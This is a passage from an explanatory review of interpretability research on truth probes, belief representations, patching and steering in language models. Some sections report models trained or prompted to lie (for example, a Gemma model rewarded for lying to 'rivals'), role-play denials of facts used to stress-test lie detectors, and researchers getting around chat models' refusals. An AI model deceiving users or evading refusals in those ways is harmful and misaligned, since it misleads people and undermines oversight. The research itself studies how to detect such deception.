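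Another experiment asked for the name of the tall character. The second prompt swapped Alice's trait with Carol's, so the right answer changed from Alice to Carol. Patching the sentences about Alice and Carol moved the model towards the new answer. Patching the later sentences, about Bob and David, again had no effect. The answers to both questions could be read from the patched activations of these later sentences, but the model did not use that information.

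The model does use information about the previous character for other questions. For the question "Who came after Alice?", the second prompt swapped Alice and Carol, so that David, not Bob, followed Alice. When Bogdan and Lindsey patched only the sentences about Bob and David, the model's answer shifted from "Bob" towards "David". The effect was larger when they patched keys, which attention heads use to find a token, than when they patched values, which carry what the heads copy from it. The model seems to answer by finding the token marked "the previous character is Alice" and taking the name there.

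That experiment concerns the copy of Alice's name. To test the copy of her trait, Bogdan and Lindsey asked the model whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. They used steering instead of patching because activations on "Bob is cool" from a prompt in which Alice is uncool might already contain the conclusion that the two conflict, and patching would carry that conclusion over too. On the word "cool", they added the direction for "the previous character is uncool" and subtracted the one for "the previous character is tall". This made the model more likely to report a conflict, and steering the opposite way made it less likely. Steering worked on the input to the feed-forward blocks but not on the keys and values, so the feed-forward blocks probably compare the two traits.

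The copy of "tall" on Bob's words therefore has no effect when the model is asked whether anyone is tall or who is tall, but it does affect the answer when the model is asked whether neighbours conflict. This fits Elga and Rayo's account of fragmented minds. A researcher who tested only direct questions like the first two would have found no effect and might have called the copy an unused leftover.

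The patching left Alice's own sentence in place, so the experiments don't show whether the model would use the copy if the original were missing. They also covered only one model, answering without reasoning first. In a separate test, Bogdan and Lindsey gave models sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which push a model to hold two relationships at a single word. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually succeeded. Newer models may therefore be able to use copies that Qwen3-32B ignores.

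### How a true copy can look like a false belief

A poorly trained probe could make it seem that a model falsely believes Bob has Alice's trait. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for "tall" on passages in which neighbouring characters always share a trait. The directions for the current and previous characters will then both predict the label, and the probe may rely on both, as in the two-coordinate example. Given "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the probe could detect "tall" in the activations on the words about Bob. The researcher might conclude that the model believes Bob is tall, when the activations only represent, correctly, that the previous character is tall.

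A more careful probe would avoid this mistake because the two directions are nearly perpendicular. If the training passages give neighbouring characters unrelated traits and the label always refers to the current character, putting weight on the copy doesn't improve the probe's accuracy. Bogdan and Lindsey warn that the problem extends to sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many candidate features. Researchers often name a feature by looking at the text where it is most active. A feature for "the previous character is tall" would be most active on text about a different character, so it could be mislabelled.

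A researcher who finds a false association therefore has to check whether the information is true of something other than the entity she had in mind, as well as whether the probe itself produced the association.

### Earlier evidence that readable is not the same as used

Unused information also appears outside lists of characters. Ravichander and colleagues, in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), trained networks on tasks that either did or did not require a linguistic property, such as the tense of a verb or whether its subject is singular. Probes could read the property about equally well in both cases. This held even when the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, so pretrained vectors could not be the only explanation.

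In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how its word predictions changed. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor predictor of how much the model relied on that property.

These results don't show that most readable information is inert. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences of the form "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". He found features that responded strongly to particular names and removed fifteen of them at once. Ablation reduced the model's preference for the matching name by 0.7, on a scale where the right name's average lead was 3.73, so the features contributed to the answer. They weren't necessary for it, since the model still preferred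 the right name on 98% of prompts after the removal. The features that responded most selectively tended to have weaker effects.

### Knowledge that a model refuses to state

Some information has no effect on a model's answers because the model declines to answer. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied questions that chat models usually refuse, such as the average IQ of a country's population or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They got around the refusals and used the models' answers as labels. They then showed each model the neutral phrase "This document describes" followed by the name of the country or occupation, and trained linear probes to predict the answers from the activations.

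The probes worked well for many attributes. In the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the correlation between predictions and answers was around 0.7 for most attributes and above 0.9 for some, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Probes trained on the original models, before developers taught those models to refuse, sometimes worked on the chat versions too, so the refusal training had evidently left much of the information in place.

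Shrivastava and Holtzman say in their abstract that the chat models actively use this information. As evidence, they asked the models which of two countries or occupations ranked higher on an attribute, for 15,000 pairs of each kind, and worked out an overall ranking from the replies. For gemma-2-9b-it, the rankings of occupations by IQ and by percentage of women both correlated above 0.7 with the probe's rankings.

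This shows that the probe's readings correlate with the model's comparisons, but not that the model uses what the probe reads. Both could depend on something else in the activation, such as how much education an occupation requires. To show use, the researchers would have needed to intervene along the probe's direction, which they did not do. They also had to get around refusals to obtain the comparisons, so the result doesn't show an effect on ordinary conversations. Elsewhere in the paper, they write more cautiously that the results hint that models may be using the representations.

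Even so, this case shows why researchers shouldn't infer that information is inert from a model's refusal to answer. The refusal doesn't show whether the information would have shaped an answer. To test that, researchers need prompts that the model will answer and where the association could affect the answer. Shrivastava and Holtzman suggest one such case, in which a user mentions an occupation and asks for advice on what to study.

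### How much of this information is false?

Very little of this evidence concerns false associations about the world. Alice is tall in the story, and the copy on Bob's words records this accurately. The tense of a verb and the period of a book are also facts about the text. In the study of refused knowledge, many of the attributes have no reliable true value, and Shrivastava and Holtzman say they don't have or endorse one. Descriptions of activations contain many false claims, but most of them probably come from the verbalizer. The closest thing to an example is "Thailand" among GPT-2's top tokens for Sukarno, but nobody showed that it amounted to a claim about him or that it had no effect.

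These studies show that a model can carry information it doesn't use for a given question. Unused false associations are therefore possible, but none of the studies shows that they occur or measures how common they are.

There is some reason to expect models to carry false associations they do not use. Nothing checks whether the attributes a model gathers from a name are true, and training does not directly correct an error that never affects the output. On the other hand, the copies that Bogdan and Lindsey found are accurate because the model makes them from information it uses. A false association needs some other source, such as training text that confuses two athletes. An error strong enough for a probe to read may also often be strong enough to affect some answers.

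Researchers are also more likely to notice a false association if it has effects. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English messages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, apparently because the model had taken slight, misleading cues as signs that the user was a native Russian speaker. They later found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. They investigated because of the strange replies, and would have had no reason to if the association had never changed a reply.

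A direct measurement would start with questions that a model answers correctly. Researchers would train an attribute probe on some entities, apply it to others and collect the cases where it reads a wrong attribute. They would have to discard cases where the probe had inferred the attribute from something else or picked up information about a neighbouring entity. In each remaining case, they would replace the wrong attribute with another and check whether any answer changed, including answers to indirect questions. The share of cases where no answer changed would be an estimate of how common inert false associations are for that model and range of prompts.

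## What does a truth probe respond to?

Suppose a basketball player's name carries an unused link to baseball. Whether this misleads a truth probe depends on how the model produces the signal that the probe reads. If the signal comes from comparing a statement with what the model recalls, the link matters only if it is part of the comparison. But a truth probe may also respond to other properties that correlated with truth in its training data, such as whether an answer obeys an instruction.

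### How a model could come to mark statements as true

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues built a very small transformer that develops a truth direction, and worked out how that direction forms.

They start from the idea that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a text already contains a false statement, a model can predict the rest better by giving further false statements a higher probability. As evidence, they used news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event mentioned took place. Only about 2% of the events were marked as certainly false, but two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This support is indirect, because an article can correctly report that an event didn't happen.

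Each training sequence consists of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Every subject has exactly one correct attribute. In most sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. The model can therefore predict the second attribute better if it encodes whether the first was correct.

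The transformer has one attention layer and no feed-forward blocks. By the time it reaches the second subject, attention has added together what the first subject and the first attribute contribute. In the trained model, a subject adds the vector for its correct attribute and subtracts its own vector. An attribute adds the vector for the subject it belongs to and subtracts its own. If all these contributions have equal strength, a true statement cancels out:

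(Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0

A false statement, that the capital of France is Rome, leaves a remainder:

(Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome)

If the four vectors are perpendicular and each has length 1, the remainder has a squared length of 4.

A linear probe can't yet detect the difference, because the remainder points in a different direction for every false statement. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the next step, the usual rescaling of each activation, makes the difference detectable, because rescaling an activation with a large remainder shrinks its other parts. Suppose that every activation also contains a shared part of length 1, unrelated to the statement. After a true statement, the activation consists only of this shared part, which keeps its length of 1. After the false one, the remainder brings the total length to √(1 + 4), so rescaling to length 1 shrinks the shared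 part to 1/√5, or about 0.45. A probe that measures the shared part can then separate true from false with a single cut-off.

The model also uses this difference. Its prediction for the next attribute is sharper after a true statement than after a false one.

In a version where 99% of the sequences were true, the model memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches of training, but the truth signal appeared only after about 7,500. Small transformers with feed-forward blocks also memorised first and developed the truth signal later when Ravfogel and colleagues trained them on simple English statements. This order makes sense because a model must memorise the correct attribute before it can compare a statement with it.

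Ravfogel and colleagues present the mechanism as a proof of concept and doubt that large models work in exactly this way. But Llama-3-8B behaves as their hypothesis about neighbouring statements predicts. When two false sentences came before a statement instead of two true ones, the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of about 4.6, and adding the truth direction tended to raise it again. This suggests that the model tracks how reliable a text is, but doesn't show that it does so by comparing recalled attributes with stated ones.

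### What the comparison implies for a stray association

In the toy model, "true" means "agrees with what the model memorised". If the training text usually gave a subject the wrong attribute, the model would memorise that attribute and mark the correct one as a mismatch, as one would expect with an ordinary false belief.

An inert false association is different because the correct attribute wins. The toy model doesn't cover this case, since each subject has only one attribute to recall, but it is easy to extend. Suppose the model recalls "basketball" with strength 1 and "baseball" with a smaller strength s. To keep things simple, consider only the attribute vectors and ignore the subject vectors. The remainder is then what the model recalls minus what the statement says. Its squared length depends on whether the comparison uses only the winning attribute or everything the model recalls:

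| Statement | Winner only | Everything recalled | Everything recalled, s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She plays basketball | 0 | s² | 0.16 |
| She plays baseball | 2 | 1 + (1 − s)² | 1.36 |
| She plays tennis | 2 | 2 + s² | 2.16 |

If the comparison uses only the winner, the association doesn't affect a truth probe. If it uses everything, the association makes the true statement look slightly less true and the statement about baseball look less false than the one about tennis. But with a cut-off of 1, halfway between an ordinary true statement and an ordinary false one, the probe still classifies all three statements correctly as long as s is below 1.

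In a real model, a losing attribute could have more influence than this. Geva and colleagues found that the eventual answer often ranks far below other words in the activation on the entity's name, and ranks above them only after attention has selected it. A comparison that used the activation before this selection might give "baseball" at least as much weight as "basketball". The truth probe could then be wrong about a player whose sport the model always states correctly.

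However, an association that shifts the truth signal may not be completely inert. In the toy model, the signal affects how confidently the model predicts what comes next. If "She plays baseball" registers as less false than it should, the model will predict the text after it slightly more confidently. The association would then be inert for direct questions about her sport but not for text that follows a claim about it.

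No published experiment appears to test which kind of comparison real models make. Following the extended example, researchers could find athletes whose names the model associates with a wrong sport that never affects its answers, then compare the truth probe's scores for that sport and for an unrelated one. If "She plays baseball" consistently scores higher than "She plays tennis", losing attributes take part in the comparison. An easier version would be to retrain the toy model with a common and a rare attribute for each subject.

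### Recall or truth?

The closest evidence is about wrong associations that determine the model's answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true.

One study tested LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 factual prompts and divided their wrong answers into two groups. It blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, it classed the error as an associated hallucination, such as completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", a city that training text often links to him. If the change was smaller, it classed the error as unassociated, such as naming Portland as the birthplace of someone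 the model knows nothing about. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Existing detection methods could distinguish LLaMA's unassociated errors from correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.86–0.93. For associated errors, the AUROC was 0.48–0.69, which ranges from chance to weak detection. Cheang and colleagues also tried to train the model to decline questions it would get wrong and answer the others. It learned to decline 82% of the questions that led to unassociated errors but only 33% of those that led to associated ones.

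These results partly follow from the method, because Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by how much they depended on the subject. As a check, they also altered the activations on the subject's name and on the final token, which they hadn't used for sorting, and associated errors again behaved like correct answers.

Associated errors are also the ones users are likely to see when they ask about well-known subjects. They made up 14% of LLaMA's answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers, compared with 1% for the most obscure subjects.

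This is a serious problem for anyone using a probe to catch factual errors, but less so for anyone trying to learn what a model believes. A model that recalls "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace and says so may well have a false belief, and a belief probe should classify the answer as something the model takes to be true. The toy model gives the same result, because what it states matches what it recalls.

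The strength of recall also cannot explain all the earlier successes of truth probes. Marks and Tegmark's probes separated true from false statements written by the researchers, including pairs about the same city. The model has the same stored information about the city in both cases, so the probe must respond to whether the stated attribute fits. In Cheang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the model always wrote the answer itself, so the statement matched what it recalled whenever it answered from an association.

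Cheang and colleagues show that a wrong attribute can look like a right one when it determines the answer. They didn't examine inert associations, which are wrong attributes that don't determine the answer, so the main question about them remains open.

### Obedience, likelihood and role

A probe that has learned something other than truth may still do well on the kind of data it was trained on. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by having models play characters who deny basic facts.

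They count a model as lying whenever it contradicts its default belief, even if the character it is playing would believe the statement. The default belief is what the model's ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, and they checked consistency by sampling five answers to each question. This definition stretches the usual meaning of lying, but they chose it because a falsehood can do a user the same harm whatever the model's internal reason for producing it.

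Three models each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters, for a total of 8,916 answers. The characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the world of Star Trek. For example, Llama 3.3 70B answered as an assistant that the 1969 Moon landing was real, and as a conspiracy theorist that the government had filmed it in Hollywood.

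In these data, a probe can succeed just by detecting the character's system prompt, the opening instruction that tells the model whom to play. The researchers therefore made a second version of the data in which both answers follow the character's prompt, so the conspiracy theorist gives the true answer in one copy of the conversation and the false answer in the other.

They also built three smaller datasets, each of which sets truth against one possible confounder:

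- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After many rounds of wrong answers, another wrong answer is far more likely than a right one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt explicitly allows the model to agree or disagree with her.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for a number in square brackets. To the question "What is 7 + 6?", the correct answer is (13), in the wrong brackets, and the incorrect answer is [11], in the right ones.

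The first row of the table below shows a classic truth probe, which von Klinski and colleagues trained on statements about cities and Spanish words, as in Marks and Tegmark's work, together with negated versions. The second probe uses the same statements as replies in a chat. The third reads the model's activations as it answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?". The fourth learned from a large set of truthful and dishonest answers to identical prompts. All the figures are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

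| Probe | Characters, own prompts | Characters, shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic truth probe | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Paired answers | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

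On compliance, the classic truth probe had an AUROC of 0.070, which means it almost always ranked the wrong answer in the right brackets above the right answer in the wrong brackets. All but one of the earlier probes that the researchers tried had the same fault on this model. The exception scored 0.956 on compliance but 0.196 on the characters, so it seems to have been reversed in general.

Which confounder distorts the probe's output depends on the model. On Gemma 4 31B, the classic recipe produced a probe that scored 0.514 on compliance, which is at chance, but 0.001 on persona belief, because its output tracked Nora's beliefs almost perfectly.

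The probe in the last row is also a simple linear classifier. It differs mainly in its training data, which includes questions where the prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer. For instance, the prompt says to answer "No" to every question, and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The answer "Yes" gets the label "true" although it disobeys the prompt and the model is very unlikely to give it. Even without the new training data, reading the activation at the end of the reply raised the classic probe's score on the characters from 0.628 to 0.900, but its compliance score was still only 0.164. Adding the disobedient answers to the training data raised the compliance score to 1.000.

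The perfect scores on the three small datasets are not surprising, since the researchers designed the training data to remove those confounders. The results on the characters are better evidence, because the probe's training data contained no role-play. The probe did worst on characters from fiction. With the shared prompt, its AUROC for a British wizard was 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3 27B.

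These data can't distinguish a probe that reads the model's default belief from one that reads what is actually the case. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the assistant answered wrongly, so default belief and fact always agree in the remaining questions, and both probes would get the same scores. To tell them apart, researchers would need questions that the assistant consistently answers wrongly.

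### When truth seems to disappear

The compliance results are an example of a more general problem, which Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls perfect aliasing. If two labels agree on every training example, the training data cannot show which of them a probe has learned.

Jayabahu demonstrates this with a simple game. In the prompt, an access flag is set to 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks the model for the flag's value. The model should give the true value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. It replies with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by detecting a particular letter.

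For an ally, the true value and the answer that the game calls for are the same. A researcher who trains a probe only on allies can label the data with either and get an identical probe. For a rival, the two labels are opposites, and it follows that

AUROC for the called-for answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

because swapping the labels reverses every comparison between a positive and a negative case. A probe that looks hopeless at detecting the truth must therefore look excellent at detecting the called-for answer, and no further experiment is needed to establish this.

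Jayabahu trained one model, a version of Gemma-2-9B, with rewards for lying to rivals, and it lied to them every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on allies had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rivals. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three training runs, so the true value was still decodable. The first probe's low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

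The second probe can't have done this just by combining the called-for answer with the user's role. The true value equals the called-for answer for allies and its opposite for rivals. No weighted sum of answer and role gives that pattern, so the activations must contain something beyond these two.

They may contain only a copy of the prompt, which states the value outright. Jayabahu therefore made a version in which the model has to work the value out, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the probe's score was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, so the probe wasn't reading a simple copy. However, none of the models lied reliably in this version. The probe trained on both roles also had labelled lies to learn from and about twice as many examples as the other probe, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement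 came from separating the two labels.

A probe trained on allies may follow either the truth or the called-for answer, because aliasing makes the two indistinguishable in the training data. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the truth, such probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth.

Even a probe that passes every check on honest answers can be misleading. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded prompts for the game and trained a new probe on the allies for each. The AUROCs for truth on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe trained on another wording and left unchanged scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14, so the wordings probably hadn't reversed the model's representation of truth. For one wording, both probes were perfect on allies, but on rivals the new one scored 0.080 and the old one 0.986. Leaving a probe unchanged is not always better, though.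 When Jayabahu applied a probe trained on stated values to values that a model had to work out, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000.

A surprising verdict on "She plays basketball" may likewise come from aliased training labels and not from a false association in the model.

### Sensitivity to context

A truth probe can score the same sentence differently depending on what comes before it. Some of this variation is appropriate. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text saying that four children in a picture are playing in water, which makes the claim that they are wet more likely to be true. A probe that ignored the first statement would miss information that the model needs to take into account.

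The researchers tested probes on pairs of this kind and on school science questions, mainly with Llama 2 models. One probe, trained on science questions without supporting statements, gave a conclusion an average probability of 0.50 on its own, 0.78 after supporting statements and 0.24 after contradicting ones. These changes were in the right direction, but replacing the supporting statements with random characters moved the probe about as much, on average, and unrelated statements had about 90% of the effect.

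When Schouten and colleagues included supporting statements in the training data, these two figures fell to about 52% and 58%. Part of the improvement came from a stronger response to relevant statements, so the probes still responded substantially to irrelevant ones.

Longer conversations can reverse a probe altogether. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. They measured its performance with a margin:

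margin = score of the correct answer − score of the incorrect answer

added up over all the questions. A negative total means that the probe tends to rank the incorrect answers higher.

Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The probe's margin on basic science questions soon became negative. This could just be the aliasing problem again, since the probe had been trained on ordinary answers, where the correct answer is also the one the assistant ought to give. They therefore trained a new probe on data that included opposite-day questions with their factual labels.

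The new probe still reversed in other conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it praised the power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the subject of the conversation. The researchers had inserted these conversations as if the model had written them, but a conversation it did take part in had a similar effect.

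The model's own answers changed along with the probe's. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. The probe thus seems to have followed what the model would say at that point in the conversation. Chakras are a clearer case than consciousness, where the correct answers are debatable.

Two results give reason to doubt that the model's beliefs had changed. When the model played both sides of a scripted argument, the probe's readings switched back and forth with the speaker. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun barely affected the readings, although its content was just as false. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations fit the role the model is playing, as Shanahan and colleagues' account of role-play would suggest, and don't necessarily reflect what it believes. If so, a mid-conversation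 reading can be accurate about the role but wrong about the model's default belief.

The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. Tests on small models may therefore make truth probes look more stable than they are on large ones.

### Unfamiliar statements

Many statements are neither true nor false of the real world, but a truth probe still has to put them on one side of its boundary. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters which side these statements are put on, using 21 models and statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words.

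Some of the extra statements came from fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others were about invented things that could not have appeared in any model's training data, such as the claim that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates. The researchers trained a probe with all of these labelled as not true, then retrained it with one group labelled as true. They counted how many factually true statements the probe classified as true before retraining and as not true afterwards.

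Few statements changed sides. The typical share was below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. Those that did were often ambiguous or obscure. One was that Lima is in the United States, which is true of Lima, Ohio.

The models' answers were much less stable. Dies and colleagues put 100 of the extra statements in the prompt and asked the model to label factually true statements as true, false or neither. After invented statements about cities, the typical model stopped accepting just over half of the true statements about cities that it had accepted before, compared with 27% after fictional ones.

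Dies and colleagues show that the boundary between true and false statements depends only slightly on how a researcher labels unfamiliar ones. Their retrained probes read activations from statements without the 100 extra sentences, so only the labels changed, not the activations. The result therefore doesn't show that a model's internal representation of truth stays stable while its answers change. To test that, researchers would have to run an unchanged probe on the prompts that changed the answers.

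### How far better training data can go

Several of these failures disappeared or shrank when researchers changed the training data, so they don't show that truth probes never read truth or that each new test will reveal another shortcut. Including disobedient answers fixed the confusion with compliance, including examples of lies recovered the truth in Jayabahu's game, and including supporting statements reduced the effect of irrelevant text. Negated statements had earlier helped in much the same way. In these cases, the repaired probe was still a linear classifier on the same model's activations, so the information must have been available to the first probe.

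This kind of repair has limits. A researcher has to know the confounder and have examples in which it differs from truth. For deception, the researcher may need labelled lies from a model that nobody has yet caught lying. The opposite-day examples, meant to make the probe robust, also didn't prevent it from reversing in a conversation about chakras.

One failure on Gemma 4 31B is harder to explain. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on the characters with their own prompts and passed all three confounder tests, with 1.000 for likelihood, 1.000 for persona belief and 0.990 for compliance. Yet its AUROC was 0.171 when true and false answers shared a character's prompt. The information was available, since von Klinski and colleagues' own probe scored 0.988 on the same answers.

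The probe passed the test with Nora, which was meant to detect whether it was following the character. That would otherwise be a plausible explanation, because a flat-earther who says that the Earth is round would be lying. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other, unidentified confounders. A stray association could be one, since none of their tests includes false statements that match something the model recalls but doesn't use.

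## Does changing a representation show that the model uses it?

If a belief is something a model uses, a probe's reading alone can't show that the model has a belief. A researcher also has to change the activation and see whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark's truth direction passed this kind of test, since adding it made a model treat false statements as true. But these tests can miss information that the model uses, and they can produce an effect that never occurs when the model runs normally.

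### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer?

A truth probe adds up many pieces of information, and the model may use only some of them. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated these pieces for one probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". Their probe, the general truth direction that Bürger and colleagues described, distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98 in the activations from this experiment.

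To split the probe, they used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation as a sum of features:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f is a number for how active that feature is on the current input. The autoencoder had 16,384 features. The probe's score is then approximately a sum as well:

w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of w·d, which is the feature's weight in the probe. They also ranked them by how much a small change in the feature would alter the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Chance would give fewer than one, so the rankings are related, but most of the features with the largest weights in the probe were not among those the output was most sensitive to.

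They then removed features by subtracting their contributions from the activation. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only in the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removals had not simply broken it. But the probe's score moved about five times as far when they removed probe-only features as when they removed shared ones. The probe-only features therefore behave somewhat like inert associations, since removing them changes the probe's reading but leaves most of the model's answers unchanged.

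The difference shrank in further tests. Across five random seeds, removing shared features flipped 10.5% of answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 5.9%. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the data and removed them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%.

Shared features might seem to have an unfair advantage, because one of the rankings selects for an effect on the output. But the top features of that ranking did no better by themselves than the top features of the probe, as a comparison of sets of 16 features shows:

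| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by weight in the probe and activity together | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Largest weights in the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Largest estimated effect on the output | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The paper's title seems too strong given the result in the top row. Tiwari and colleagues chose these features by their contribution to the probe's score, which depends on both their activity and their weights. Removing them had almost the same effect as removing the whole truth direction, which flipped 18.1% of answers. Researchers can therefore use the probe to find features that the model uses, but the probe's weights alone don't identify those features well.

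Removing the shared features lowered the model's accuracy from 40% to 33% in a run of 800 statements. 86 answers changed from "True" to "False", and only 4 changed the other way. Part of this imbalance arose because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but "True" answers also flipped at a higher rate (12%) than "False" ones (4%). Tiwari and colleagues explain that the shared features provide evidence for "True", so removing them favours "False".

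That explanation leaves open whether the model uses the features to determine that a statement is true or whether they merely make the word "True" more likely. A model that lies deliberately should answer "False" to a statement because it represents the statement as true. Removing that information should then make it answer "True" more often, but the flips went the other way. However, the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because Gemma often didn't follow the instruction to answer incorrectly. Always following it would have given an accuracy of 0%.

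A study of one fairly small model, at one layer and with one autoencoder, can show that the features a probe weights most heavily need not be the ones that drive the answer, but not how often this happens in other models. Even at the same layer of the same model, a different autoencoder would divide the activations into different features, which could change the percentages.

### Why the best direction to read is not the best to push

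The direction that best detects a concept is often not the one that best changes the model's behaviour. This is a problem for the simpler test of pushing the activations along the whole probe direction and observing the effect.

Let Δμ be the difference of means between true and false statements. Let Σ be the covariance within each class, which describes how much the activations vary among statements with the same truth value. If both classes have bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance, the best linear probe is

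w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Multiplying the difference of means, Δμ, by the inverse of Σ reduces the weight that Δμ alone puts on directions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth.

Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have class means that differ by Δμ = (2, 1), with within-class variances of 4 and 0.25. The best probe is w = (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4), which gives coordinate 2 more weight because it is less noisy. Its AUROC is about 0.94, compared with 0.81 for a probe along Δμ. But suppose the model's answer depends on coordinate 1. A push of length 1 along Δμ moves that coordinate by 0.89, while a push of the same length along w moves it by only 0.12.

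There is also a more general reason to expect Δμ to steer better. When the best probe's score rises from one ordinary activation to another, the activation moves, on average, along Δμ and not along w:

Cov(h, w·h) ∝ Δμ

Pushing along w therefore makes a change unlike the one that normally goes with a higher score.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a series of directions,

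w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the best probe, and a very large one gives the difference of means. A fair comparison also has to take into account how much each push disturbs the model in general. They therefore compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98 for truthfulness and sentiment, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe had 21–64% of the effect of steering along the difference of means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and directions between them did better. This advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched. Across ten layers, three models and two concepts, steering worked better along directions closer to the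 difference of means in 59 of 60 cases. Sadeghi and Becker calculated their directions from the formula, so the exact figures may not carry over to probes trained in other ways.

The model may still use the information that a probe reads even if pushing the representation along the probe's direction has little effect. A large effect from pushing along the difference of means doesn't validate the readings of a probe that has a different direction.

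This matters for a negative result in Kazei (2026), *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B factual questions and added a direction to the activation at the last token of the prompt. Among 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, adding a refusal direction raised the share of answers that opened with typical refusal words from 10% to 97%, although only 30% became full refusals. A direction for correctness had no comparable effect. Pushing towards correctness and pushing away from it gave similar results, which depended on the size of the push. The few answers that changed were mostly on the same borderline questions.

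This is weak evidence that the model doesn't use information about correctness. Kazei's correctness probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier without access to the activations, so there may have been little information about correctness for the push to change. The task also matters, because a push towards "true" can change how a model judges a statement already in the prompt, as in Marks and Tegmark's experiments, but it can't supply the name of an actor that the model never learned.

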